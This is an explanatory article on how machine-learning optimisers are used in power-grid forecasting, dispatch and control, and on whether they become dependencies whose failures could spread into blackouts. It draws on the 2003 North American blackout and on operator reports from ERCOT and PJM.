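# Can AI systems that optimise power grids become dependencies whose failures spread through critical infrastructure?

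## How is a power grid kept in balance, and how does one fault become a blackout?

An electric power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity from producers to users. Grid operators have used computers for decades to forecast demand, choose which plants run and warn of overloads. Many now also use machine learning. An optimiser is software that forecasts, schedules or controls grid resources to meet a goal, such as low cost within safety limits, and an AI optimiser is one that relies on machine learning. Such a tool becomes a dependency when the grid's remaining resources could not compensate for its loss or errors in time.

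How much equipment still works after a failure, and how much time there is to respond, depend first on power engineering and then on AI. Staff have hours to work around a crash in the program that plans tomorrow's schedule, but when a large power station drops off the network, the remaining equipment has seconds to respond.

### Balance, frequency and voltage

In *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the joint government inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout, identified two physical facts that make a grid hard to run. First, electricity travels at close to the speed of light and is too expensive to store in bulk, so generators have to produce it at the moment of use. Second, operators cannot control which path it takes without equipment that is too expensive for general use. Current divides among all the paths open to it, and more of it takes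 the paths with lower impedance (the alternating-current version of resistance). Cheaper batteries have weakened the point about storage somewhat since 2004, but batteries also have to charge or discharge by the right amount at the right moment.

A grid's frequency shows whether generation matches demand. Across a whole interconnection, which may cover half a continent, the conventional generators spin in step, at a speed that gives 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in those spinning machines, and they slow down. When there is too much generation, they speed up. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, compares the grid to a water tank in its *Balancing and Frequency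 Control Reference Document* (2021). The pumps are the generators, the customers drain the tank, and the water level is the frequency. Utilities that join their tanks together share one level, and a failed pump lowers it less than it would in any single tank.

Voltage has to be managed more locally. It depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and power lines. Reactive power does not travel far when lines are heavily loaded, so a city can run short of it while the grid as a whole has plenty. Low voltage can damage motors and, in severe cases, leads to collapse. High voltage can break down insulation.

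### Decisions from a day ahead to a fraction of a second

Balancing the grid starts a day or more ahead, with a forecast of demand and of wind and solar output. The operator uses the forecast to decide which plants will run, a step called commitment. This has to be done in advance because a large thermal station can take many hours to start. A bad forecast does no harm by itself, but it leaves a shortage or surplus the next day that something else has to cover.

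The next step is dispatch, which sets how much each resource produces or consumes. In 2004 the Task Force described dispatch as typically hourly, but operators now usually repeat it every few minutes. The underlying mathematical problem, called optimal power flow, is to find the cheapest dispatch that respects the network's physical limits.

Demand does not hold still between one dispatch and the next, so a program called automatic generation control makes corrections. Every few seconds it takes in measured frequency and the measured flows to neighbouring areas and computes one number, the area control error. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock time, NERC gives it as

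ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 hertz, is the area's agreed share of the job of holding frequency steady. In NERC's own example an area with B = −50 has arranged to import 300 MW and is importing 310, while frequency stands slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The first bracket gives −10 and the frequency term adds 5 back, so the error is −5, and the area ought to generate 5 MW more. The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is getting trustworthy measurements to the computer every few seconds.

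Central computers hardly matter in the first minute after a disturbance. Each conventional generator has a governor, which works much like a car's cruise control. It measures frequency locally and opens or closes the throttle. At a typical setting, a 3 hertz fall would raise output by the generator's full capacity, so a 600 MW unit adds about 20 MW when frequency falls by 0.1 hertz. Inertia acts even faster, because heavy rotors release energy as they slow. NERC puts the inertial effect in the first 12 seconds, governors and similar responses at roughly 10 to 60 seconds, automatic generation control at 1 to 10 minutes, and the use of further resources from 10 minutes onward. Governors only stop the fall in frequency, and the slower responses bring it back to 60 hertz.

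This layering gives some protection. If an optimiser stopped working, the governors would carry on, because they need no outside instructions. But a governor can raise output only on a generator that is running below its maximum, and commitment and dispatch determine hours or minutes earlier whether any such generators are running. A poor schedule can therefore leave the fast layers without spare capacity to draw on, even when they are working properly.

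The fast layers are changing as solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics called inverters. Inverters supply no inertia of their own and can only imitate it, with varying success, through sensing and control. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Electricity System Operability and Reliability Under Increasing Complexity* (2025), Venkat Banunarayanan of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association described a grid moving from inherent stability towards active management by hardware, software and analytics. He urged a measured pace, keeping enough rotating machines on the grid to supply inertia.

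Reserve is generation, storage or flexible demand that operators hold ready to correct an imbalance, whether the cause is a forecasting error or a breakdown. Some of it comes from generators already spinning in step with the grid, and some from generators that can start quickly or customers who have agreed to be cut off. Under NERC's scheme, the first reserves must be available within 10 minutes, and slower resources then take over so that the first can stand ready again. Losing a generator is routine, and NERC says it happens daily somewhere on an interconnection. Operators traditionally hold enough quick reserve to cover the largest single loss they think credible, which works well as long as large losses happen one at a time.

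The last layer is protection relays, which measure current and voltage locally and disconnect equipment within fractions of a second, independently of any optimiser. Most are there mainly to protect the equipment, and keeping customers supplied is secondary. Under-frequency relays protect the whole system. If frequency falls below a set point, they disconnect blocks of customers so that generation can match the remaining demand.

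### The control room's picture of the grid

Operators monitor and control the grid through an energy management system (EMS), control-room software that also estimates the grid's state and checks the effects of possible equipment failures. The EMS gets its data from a telemetry network called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which typically polls its measuring points in turn, every two to six seconds. The readings are therefore taken at slightly different times. Some are also slightly inaccurate, and a few are missing.

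The EMS uses a state estimator to make sense of this. Suppose the meters at a junction show 100 MW arriving on one line and 60 and 43 MW leaving on two others. The power entering a junction must equal the power leaving it, so at least one reading is wrong. If the three meters are equally reliable, the smallest corrections in the least-squares sense give 101 MW arriving and 59 and 42 MW leaving. A real estimator does this for thousands of readings at once, gives more weight to better meters, and can identify a badly wrong reading where enough meters overlap.

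Contingency analysis then uses the estimated state to compute the power flows that would follow each loss on a list of possible equipment losses. Errors in the estimate carry over into the results. If the model still shows a tripped line as in service, the analysis computes the consequences of each fault as if that line were still carrying power. A dispatch program that starts from the same estimate has the same problem, whether or not it uses machine learning.

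### N-1 security, and three lines between a power station and a city

Contingency analysis checks whether a grid is N-1 secure, meaning that the loss of any single component would leave the rest within their limits. For example, three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, might run side by side to carry power from a group of generators to a city.

At a total of 180 MW, each of the three lines carries 60 MW. If one fails, its flow shifts at once to the other two, which then carry 90 MW each, safely within their 100 MW rating. At a total of 210 MW, each line carries 70 MW, which looks about as safe as 60 MW on a control-room screen, but losing one line puts 105 MW on each of the remaining two. If one of them then trips, the last line carries all 210 MW, more than double its rating, and trips too. The secure limit is therefore 200 MW, or in general (n − 1) × R for n identical parallel lines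 of rating R.

So a third of the capacity in this example sits idle on a normal day to keep the grid secure. If power is cheap at one end and expensive at the other, the cheapest permitted plan runs the lines at exactly 200. A good optimiser will therefore often put the grid right at the limit. Underestimating the flow by about 5% is then enough to make the plan insecure, and nobody would notice until a line failed.

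Operators must also restore N-1 security after every failure. In the 180 MW case, the first failure does no damage, but the two remaining lines are not N-1 secure at 90 MW each, because losing another would put 180 MW on the last. Their joint limit is now 100 MW, so operators have to cut the flow by 80 MW, most likely by raising generation near the city, or bring the failed line back. The NERC policy that the Task Force described gave them 30 minutes at most. Control-room software is valuable during that time because operators have to notice the loss, work out the new limits and act on them before the next failure.

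Real power lines tolerate overloads better than the example suggests. They usually have an emergency rating above the normal one, and an overloaded line gradually heats, stretches and sags until it comes too close to a tree or other object. The Task Force reports that one line in Ohio carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. A slight overload may leave a fair amount of time to respond, if someone knows about it.

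The three lines show how a cascading failure generally works: each failure shifts stress onto other components and makes them fail. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* emphasises that each failure also weakens the system, so further failures become increasingly likely as they spread. Checking that the grid can survive any single loss is therefore not enough to keep it secure. The Task Force warned that when several components fail in one area, the failures are probably connected rather than random. A few areas of the grid guard against two simultaneous failures (N-2), for instance where two lines hang from the same towers.

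*Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems Framework* (Nazari and Varmazyari, 2026) simulates cascades on a standard test grid with 39 nodes, 10 generators and 46 lines. The simulation removes a component, recomputes the flows, lets an overloaded line fail with a likelihood that rises with its overload, and repeats until no overloads remain or the network splits. It revealed damaging sequences of failures that even N-1 and N-2 screening misses. However, as the formulas are written, the probabilities of the next failure always add up to one, so a grid with any overloaded line is certain to lose another. Applied to the three lines at 210 MW, the method would give each survivor a 50% chance of failing next and no chance that both hold. The model also leaves out voltage collapse. The results show that such sequences are possible in a test grid, but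 give little indication of how often they would happen in a real one.

### Other ways to collapse

A blackout can also start with a voltage collapse, even when no line is over its thermal limit. Rising demand or the loss of a line pulls voltage down. At lower voltage, capacitors and lines supply less reactive power, which pulls voltage down further, and equipment begins to trip.

A frequency collapse begins when the grid loses more generation than its reserves can replace in time. Under-frequency relays cut off customers to restore the balance. If they cut off too few, generators disconnect to protect their turbines from damaging vibration, and the shortage gets worse. Large swings of power can also throw generators out of step, and the grid may then break into islands. Each island has to balance supply and demand with only the plants and customers inside it, and any island that can't do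 this blacks out. Restoring power there requires "black start" generators, which can start with no outside supply.

Protective relays can spread a disturbance as well as contain it. A backup relay called a zone 3 relay measures impedance to detect faults well beyond its own line, and waits a second or two for nearer relays to act first. Heavy load at low voltage can give the same reading as a distant fault, so the relay may disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it. In the 2003 blackout, fourteen important lines tripped this way early in the cascade, and the Task Force found that every relay had operated according to its settings. The settings themselves were wrong, and because so many lines shared them, the same mistake disconnected many lines within minutes.

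### Failures that cross from one infrastructure to another

Power engineers usually use "cascading" for events within one grid, while infrastructure researchers use it for failures that spread between systems. The researchers' standard vocabulary comes from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, describe the 2001 paper's scheme of links between infrastructures as the most widely used in homeland security.

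The framework has three types of failure. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure causes a failure in a second, as when a blackout stops a water utility's pumps. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one infrastructure worsens an independent disruption in another. Gillette, Fisher and colleagues, in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, give the example of a burst water main that takes longer to repair because blocked roads delay the crew. In a common-cause failure, two or more infrastructures fail at the same time for the same reason, such as a storm.

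The scheme also applies fairly well to software. An optimiser whose bad schedule overloads a line could begin a cascade. One that goes offline during an ice storm would not have caused the damage, but it could make the damage slower to contain, which is escalation. If many operators bought the same forecasting model, a flaw in it would be a common cause of simultaneous failures, which reserves sized for one loss at a time do not cover. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) points out that these categories overlap, since a common-cause failure can set off a cascading one.

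Rinaldi and his co-authors also classified the links through which failures spread. A link is physical when one system consumes what another produces, cyber when it relies on information from another, geographic when both are in the same place, and logical when it works through something else, such as prices or human decisions. A grid's reliance on computerised control is a cyber link. How tightly two systems are linked matters at least as much as the type of link. Gillette and colleagues give the example of a water works, which can cover a short interruption in chlorine deliveries from a good stock, but whose electric pumps stop as soon as the power does. A grid's dependence on software also ranges from loose to tight. An operator who loses a day-ahead forecast can fall back on the previous one and a margin of reserve, but if a controller that adjusts batteries from second to second fails,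 nobody has time to step in.

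## What does AI do on power grids today, and how much authority does it have?

How much a tool may do by itself partly determines whether anyone has time to step in when it fails. Grid software can be sorted into four levels of authority. Software that informs gives staff a number or a warning, and they decide what to do. Software that recommends proposes a specific action that a person must approve before it takes effect. Software that acts unless stopped sends its own instructions while a person watches and can intervene. Software that acts alone works too quickly, or on too many devices, for anyone to review its instructions.

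By this measure, conventional automation already has considerable authority. Protection relays and governors act alone. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses a dispatch program called SCED (security-constrained economic dispatch). SCED sends power plants new instructions roughly every five minutes without an operator approving each one, so it acts unless stopped. Machine learning is mostly used to inform or recommend. But a learned forecast can have more influence than that level of authority suggests, because it can feed a program like SCED, and any error in it then reaches the power plants with no more review than SCED's own output gets.

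Operators must also notice that something is wrong before they can use their power to stop a program. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the operator's present and possible uses, reports that bad input data for SCED caused most of the pricing anomalies in the real-time market. Staff were looking for these with fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a tool that combines machine learning with statistical tests such as the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and its average. If a line's limit is usually near 500 MW, with a standard deviation of 20, a mistyped limit of 50 lies 22.5 standard deviations below the average and stands out. The tool would only inform staff, but its use of AI to check SCED, a conventional optimiser, is a fairly good argument for having it.

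### Forecasting demand

A demand-forecasting model uses recent consumption, the weather forecast, the hour, the day of the week and the holiday calendar to predict demand in megawatts for each coming hour or five-minute interval. Engineers train it on years of past inputs and the demand that followed, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its errors are small.

Many of these models are built from decision trees. A tree is a series of if-then questions (is it after 4 p.m., is it above 35 degrees?) with a demand figure at the end of each branch. A single tree gives a crude forecast, so a random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, each built from a different part of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. If the first trees predict 70,000 MW for hot afternoons, but demand was 1,000 MW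 lower on hot afternoons in the school holidays, a later tree can subtract most of the difference. Operators repeatedly mention XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program.

ERCOT uses two learned forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, since an empty battery can't deliver anything, whatever its power rating. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible customers, such as cryptocurrency mines that can cut their use at short notice. Both tools update hourly and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven models each make a prediction, and the tool averages them. A neural network that carries a memory of earlier inputs adds another forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. Averaging helps when the models err in different directions, but all seven presumably learn from the same ERCOT records and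 would share any errors caused by gaps in them. Staff see the results on an internal website, so the tools only inform their decisions.

ERCOT also lists forecasts it might build later, including one that would estimate how much reserve the grid needs. ERCOT calculates that need once a year, and says the result could at times fall short of what reliability requires. A machine-learning forecast could follow conditions more closely. It would also have more influence than a demand forecast, because its output would be the size of the safety margin.

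*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting project at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. A team of volunteers tried to predict net interchange, the balance of power that PJM exchanges with its neighbours. XGBoost did exceptionally well on some of the borders, and PJM planned to put it into production, but cancelled the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. Maintenance is a burden because demand can change in ways the training data doesn't cover. Pandemic restrictions, for example, cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, and a model trained on earlier years had no examples of that.

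Utilities are still adopting AI for forecasting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, has joined with Google to shift towards AI-driven forecasts. In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) listed forecasting demand and ranking maintenance jobs as current uses.

### Wind, sun and the limits of power lines

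Forecasting a wind farm's output means forecasting the weather, then using it to estimate the power. Until the turbines reach their maximum output, small errors in wind speed become larger errors in power, because the power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed. Wind 10% stronger than forecast carries about a third more power. A conventional weather model gives wind speed only for fairly large squares of the map, but a model trained on a wind farm's past output can correct for the effects of nearby hills and neighbouring turbines.

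Machine learning has recently taken over part of weather forecasting too. *AI for the Grid*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes deep-learning models that imitate physics-based weather models using little computing power and add local detail. It also notes that these forecasts can be probabilistic. For example, if 90 of 100 slightly different runs predict at least 800 MW of wind power, an operator can plan on 800 MW and hold reserve in case there is less, which a single best guess of 1,000 MW would not allow.

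These forecasts inform staff or feed the programs that commit and dispatch plants. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reporting on work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists renewables forecasting among the mainstream tools that many grids still do not use.

The same weather data can be used to set the limits of power lines. A line can safely carry more current when wind cools it, but operators have traditionally used a fixed, cautious rating. According to CSIS, AI tools now produce ratings that follow the weather, and congestion on US lines costs over $20 billion a year, so using the spare capacity could save money. If a cool wind raised the rating of the three parallel lines from 100 to 110 MW each, the N-1 secure limit would rise from 200 to 220 MW, and the cheapest plan would use all of it. A rating tool formally only informs operators, but the dispatch calculation uses its output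 as a safety limit.

### Learned shortcuts for optimal power flow

Optimal power flow can be written in a few lines if one leaves out voltage and the energy lost in the wires. Let gᵢ be the output of generator i, cᵢ its cost, and dⱼ the demand at place j. The problem is to

minimise Σ cᵢ(gᵢ)

subject to

Σ gᵢ = Σ dⱼ

gᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ gᵢ ≤ gᵢᵐᵃˣ for every generator i

|fₗ(g, d)| ≤ Fₗ for every line l

where fₗ is the flow on line l and Fₗ its limit. To make the answer N-1 secure, the solver has to satisfy the last condition again for the flows that would follow each possible failure. A grid with 10,000 lines, any of which might fail, has about 100 million such limits. Solvers can discard most of them as irrelevant, but the work is still heavy. ERCOT says its own security-constrained calculation takes so long that staff have to restrict the studies they run in real time, and it hopes machine learning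 could speed this up.

A neural network can replace the search for the answer. Engineers do the slow solving in advance, for many thousands of demand patterns, and record the best dispatch, g*(d), for each pattern d. They then train the network to predict g*(d) directly from d. In operation, the network performs only a fixed series of multiplications and additions.

The three lines show how a small error can make a plan insecure. Suppose distant generators supply the city at $20 per megawatt-hour through lines with a joint secure limit of 200 MW, and a plant in the city costs $60. If demand is 250 MW, the right answer is 200 MW from the distant generators and 50 MW from the city plant, for $7,000 an hour. A well-trained neural network might return 203 and 47. It would look excellent on average error and cost, because the error is little more than 1% of demand and the plan costs $120 an hour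 less. But the plan is insecure, because the loss of one line would put 101.5 MW on each of the other two, above their 100 MW limits.

Engineers can deal with this in three ways. They can penalise broken limits during training, which makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. They can repair the output, here by cutting 203 to 200 and raising the city plant to 50, though this is harder on a real grid, where a change at one generator shifts the flow on many lines. Or they can give the neural network's answer to a conventional solver as a starting point, so that a bad guess slows the solver but doesn't affect the grid's security. This last method gives the neural network hardly any authority, and I expect cautious operators to begin with it.

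Neither of the two American operators, ERCOT and PJM, described using a machine-learning model to dispatch power. ERCOT listed faster optimal power flow calculations as a potential use of AI, in an assessment it called preliminary. Walter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PJM had begun talks with a vendor about getting better and faster solutions for its day-ahead market.

### Reinforcement learning for switching and emergencies

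Some grid problems call for a sequence of actions, each of which changes what is possible next. Reinforcement learning deals with these by trial and error. A program observes the state of the grid, s, takes an action, a, and receives a reward, r, a number that the designers define. They might subtract a point for every megawatt of customers cut off and a thousand for an overloaded line. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

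Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of each correction. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the best next action is worth 20 and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted value of the next action is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so with α at 0.1 the estimate moves from 10 to 11. A real grid has too many states to list, so deep Q-networks use a neural network to estimate Q. The program has to make many mistakes to learn, so engineers train it on a simulator.

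Switching is a natural application for AI. Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors that connect lines, generators and transformers. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the paths open to the current, and can relieve an overload without cutting anyone off. Ten connections can be split between two busbars in 512 ways, and two such substations have 262,144 combinations. Experienced operators know some useful ones, and a trained program could look for others and recommend them. Since an overloaded line usually takes minutes to sag, a person would often have time to check the program's recommendations.

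Emergency control leaves much less time, so a program meant to stop a voltage collapse within seconds would have to act without human approval. Under-frequency relays already do, but they follow a fixed rule that an engineer can check on paper. A learned controller might cut off fewer customers by fitting its response to the situation, but nobody could simply read the rule it follows. HADREC, a project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control.

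In operators' own accounts, these uses are still research. *AI in Power Systems* (2024), published by ISON, an international network of system operators, lists rapid contingency analysis and the choice of switching arrangements among potential research areas. ERCOT lists frequency control, voltage control and recovery from blackouts as possible uses of reinforcement learning across the industry, but does not list any of them among its deployed tools.

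PJM has tested a more modest emergency tool. In 2022 a derecho, a long and fast-moving line of storms, left the area of the utility American Electric Power with 16 transmission outages. PJM told the utility to cut customers off before anything else failed, because of the risk of a cascade. PJM's procedures suited one possible failure and one overload at a time, but it faced ten possible failures and several overloads. PJM staff and their co-authors later developed a better method, as Walter and colleagues recount. An optimisation finds how much load to cut to relieve all the overloads together, and a clustering algorithm then proposes alternative sets of local feeders to switch off. The method passed its tests, but an internal discussion at PJM suggested that operators would still need to verify each plan before sending it out, so the tool would only make recommendations.

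### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a large group of distributed energy resources, such as home batteries, car chargers and thermostats, that software runs as one plant. The software forecasts how much the devices can supply or stop consuming, and offers the total to a market or a utility. When the market or utility sends an instruction, the software divides the work among the devices, measures their response and corrects any deviation.

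A company might control 10,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, with a combined capacity of 50 MW. If it forecasts that 2,000 of them will be empty, offline or set aside by their owners, it offers 40 MW. When the grid operator asks for 20 MW, the software sends each of the 8,000 available batteries a target of 2.5 kilowatts. If the meters show that only 18 MW has arrived, the software raises the target to about 2.8 kilowatts. Machine learning helps mainly with the forecast and the choice of devices, for instance by estimating which households tend to override their thermostats.

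Utilities have switched off air conditioners and water heaters in bulk by radio signal for decades. So it seems too strong to claim, as CSIS does, that only recent advances in AI make it possible to coordinate thousands or millions of devices in real time. AI plausibly adds finer control, with a separate schedule for each home.

Someone else sets the total, but this software controls each device on its own, because nobody can approve 8,000 commands one by one. Of the applications covered here, virtual power plants probably come closest to letting software that relies on machine learning control equipment with no person in between. Enlit's account of the IEA's work lists them among technologies that have been on the market for a decade but still have low uptake. The US Department of Energy projects, according to CSIS, that they could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030.

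Utility Dive reports that Patti Poppe, chief executive of the Californian utility PG&E, expects the company's total electricity consumption to double in five to ten years. She said that using AI to optimise distributed resources could limit growth in peak demand to 10% on the existing infrastructure. PG&E may not achieve this ambition, but if it did, it would be relying on software for capacity that it would otherwise have had to build.

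### Language models in the control room

Operators first used language models to answer questions about documents. PJM's rules fill several manuals, a tariff and an operating agreement, and staff used to ask a colleague where to find things. PJM loaded the public documents into Microsoft's Copilot Studio and gave a group of staff a chatbot that answers questions about them. Such chatbots typically search the documents for passages that match the question, then use a language model to write an answer from them. After several months of testing, Walter and colleagues judged the chatbot imperfect but potentially a significant help to productivity. ISON describes similar assistants for corporate policies, desk procedures and protocols. These assistants only provide information, and staff can check the answers against the source documents.

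An earlier attempt to have software read outage tickets was less successful. Utilities send PJM these tickets about planned outages, and some indicate that new equipment is about to go live. PJM staff sort them by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Researchers trained several models to do the sorting, and XGBoost gave the best balance between false alarms and misses. But each utility writes its tickets differently, so the text had to be prepared differently for each one, and PJM decided to leave this critical job to human judgment.

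A more ambitious use of AI is to assist control-room operators. When a line trips, an operator may get dozens of alarms within seconds, for open breakers, low voltages, overloads and lost signals. An assistant could group the alarms by time and place, name the likeliest cause and bring up the right procedure. ERCOT envisions language models that go through large amounts of telemetry and recommend emergency actions, including cutting off customers. In the same paper, it warns that these models lack safety guardrails, aren't adapted to physical principles, and have limited reliability in critical applications because they are probabilistic. That warning fits poorly with using them in emergencies, and ERCOT's answer is to treat them as supporting tools under expert oversight.

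*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E), lists an assistant for system operation as an application. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has a language model for the electric grid called eGridGPT. Neither shows that control rooms routinely use such tools.

Some agents go further and run studies. An engineer might ask what would happen if a certain line were out of service at six tomorrow evening. The language model opens the relevant grid model, removes the line, runs a conventional power-flow program, compares the results with the limits and writes a summary. The conventional program calculates the physics, which is reassuring, but the language model can still open the wrong case or leave an overload out of the summary. The agent acts alone only on a copy of the grid, and its role on the real grid is limited to informing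 people. This is safe enough as long as someone reads the study behind the summary.

Public money for such tools arrived in 2026. In July, Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, was funding tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and shorten the interconnection studies that a new power plant needs before it may connect. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) counts nearly 300 projects in energy, science and national security. One of them, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026), is a planning tool from a team led by Arizona State University that uses AI to work through scenarios faster. In September,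 Harrington (2026), in *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*, reported that Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading a $14.2 million project with the Long Island Power Authority to manage the grid on Long Island better with AI. These are research projects, and it is too early to say what authority their products will have.

### How many operators use AI

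In an IEA survey cited by CSIS, 70% of the grid operators who answered used AI for asset management and planning and 54% for grid development, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them. CSIS doesn't give the survey's date or the number of operators asked. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* has a chart of utilities' AI applications dated 2024, probably from the same survey.

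The 23% is likely out of date, though newer surveys aren't directly comparable. IBM, which sells AI, surveyed utility executives for *Utilities in the AI era* and found that more than two in five utilities use AI to manage energy demand, and as many use it to manage outages. The higher figure may reflect growth since 2024, or just a different group of companies and a different question. Answers also depend on what a utility counts as AI. ERCOT's paper classifies linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, as machine learning. Two utilities with the same regression forecast could correctly give opposite answers to the IEA's question.

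Surveys also disagree about autonomy. S&P Global found that energy companies have invested in AI agents faster than other industries, and put more emphasis on uses that need little or no human intervention. *Market Insight*, a study of grid operations by the consultancy Verdantix, found that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control. Both findings can be true, since an energy company may let an agent process invoices unsupervised but not let it operate circuit breakers. The Verdantix study is the relevant one for blackouts because it covers grid operations specifically.

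The IEA still saw slow and fragmented uptake of AI in 2026. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, an account of the agency's latest report, lists missing digital skills, scattered data, worries about cybersecurity and weak policy support as the obstacles. ERCOT had found similar problems in its own organisation in 2025. It had plenty of data, but much of it was incomplete or hard to reach, and few staff had training in machine learning.

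Utilities may not fully know how they use AI either. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. On 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulators opened an audit of how the state's gas, water and electric companies use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that the regulators see the increasing use of AI as a new source of risk to critical infrastructure.

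## What turns a helpful tool into one the grid cannot do without?

New York's regulators worry about a growing dependency on AI. One way to test whether the grid depends on a tool, rather than just using it heavily, is to imagine the tool failing in two ways. It could stop working, which everyone would notice, or it could keep running and give wrong answers that look normal. The grid depends on the tool if, in either case, the remaining people and systems could not do its job in the time available.

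That time has to cover noticing the failure, choosing a response and carrying it out:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available)

The fallback also needs enough generation, storage or flexible demand to work with. People usually notice at once when a tool stops working, but an error that triggers no alarm can go unnoticed for hours. A grid may therefore cope easily with losing a tool, even though undetected errors from the same tool would make the grid collapse.

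### A forecast, a dispatch program and a fast controller

Suppose an AI forecast of tomorrow's demand fails at ten in the morning. Staff can use demand from a similar past day or buy a vendor's forecast, and hold more reserve. If the AI forecast is typically wrong by 2% of a 60,000 MW peak and the substitute by 4%, the typical error grows from 1,200 to 2,400 MW. The extra reserve costs money, but operators have most of a day to arrange it. An undetected error leaves less time. If the forecast is 3,000 MW too low and nobody compares it with another, staff may find out only when the next morning's demand rises above the plan. By then it is too late to start a large thermal station, so the grid needs imports or quick-starting plants. A day-ahead forecast therefore usually passes the test, except on days when imports and quick-starting plants are already scarce.

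Operators have much less time to respond when a five-minute dispatch program fails. If it stops, power plants keep following their last instructions while automatic generation control covers the growing gap between supply and demand. On a morning when demand rises by 50 MW a minute, 500 MW of spare capacity under automatic control lasts ten minutes. After that, operators have to phone power plants to tell them how much to produce, which practised staff can probably do, at some extra cost. Wrong instructions are harder to deal with than a stoppage. If the dispatch program and the contingency analysis share a bad state estimate, an insecure plan will pass both, and only a check that uses different data would catch the error.

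If a controller tells batteries to inject power within a fifth of a second of a power station tripping, people cannot take over when it fails, because they need several seconds to read an alarm. Only equipment that already acts automatically can take over. If each battery has a local setting that makes it respond to frequency as a governor does, losing the controller makes the response somewhat less precise. But if the batteries have no such setting, and the operator has counted on them in place of spinning machines, the grid depends on the controller from its first day in service.

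### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The main precedent is the 2003 blackout, which involved no AI. It hit an area of eight American states and Ontario with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Power took four days to return in some places, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout started in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The reliability coordinator, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours together, was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). Software failed at both FirstEnergy and MISO that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

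*How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the Task Force's interim report of November 2003, describes how MISO's state estimator stopped producing usable results at about 12:15 because its model showed a line in service that was actually out. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. While working on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line had tripped, and the estimator had no automatic link to that line's status either. It kept failing until staff phoned the neighbouring operator, PJM, at about 15:29 to ask about the line. Full automatic operation resumed at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

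FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and operators received no further alarms. The server running the program failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over automatically. The program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A backup server helps when the hardware fails, but not when the fault is in the program that both servers run.

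The system paged FirstEnergy's computer staff about the servers. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, because the diagnostics showed every process running. But the alarm program was still frozen. The staff didn't check with the control room, and no operator told them about the missing alarms until 15:42.

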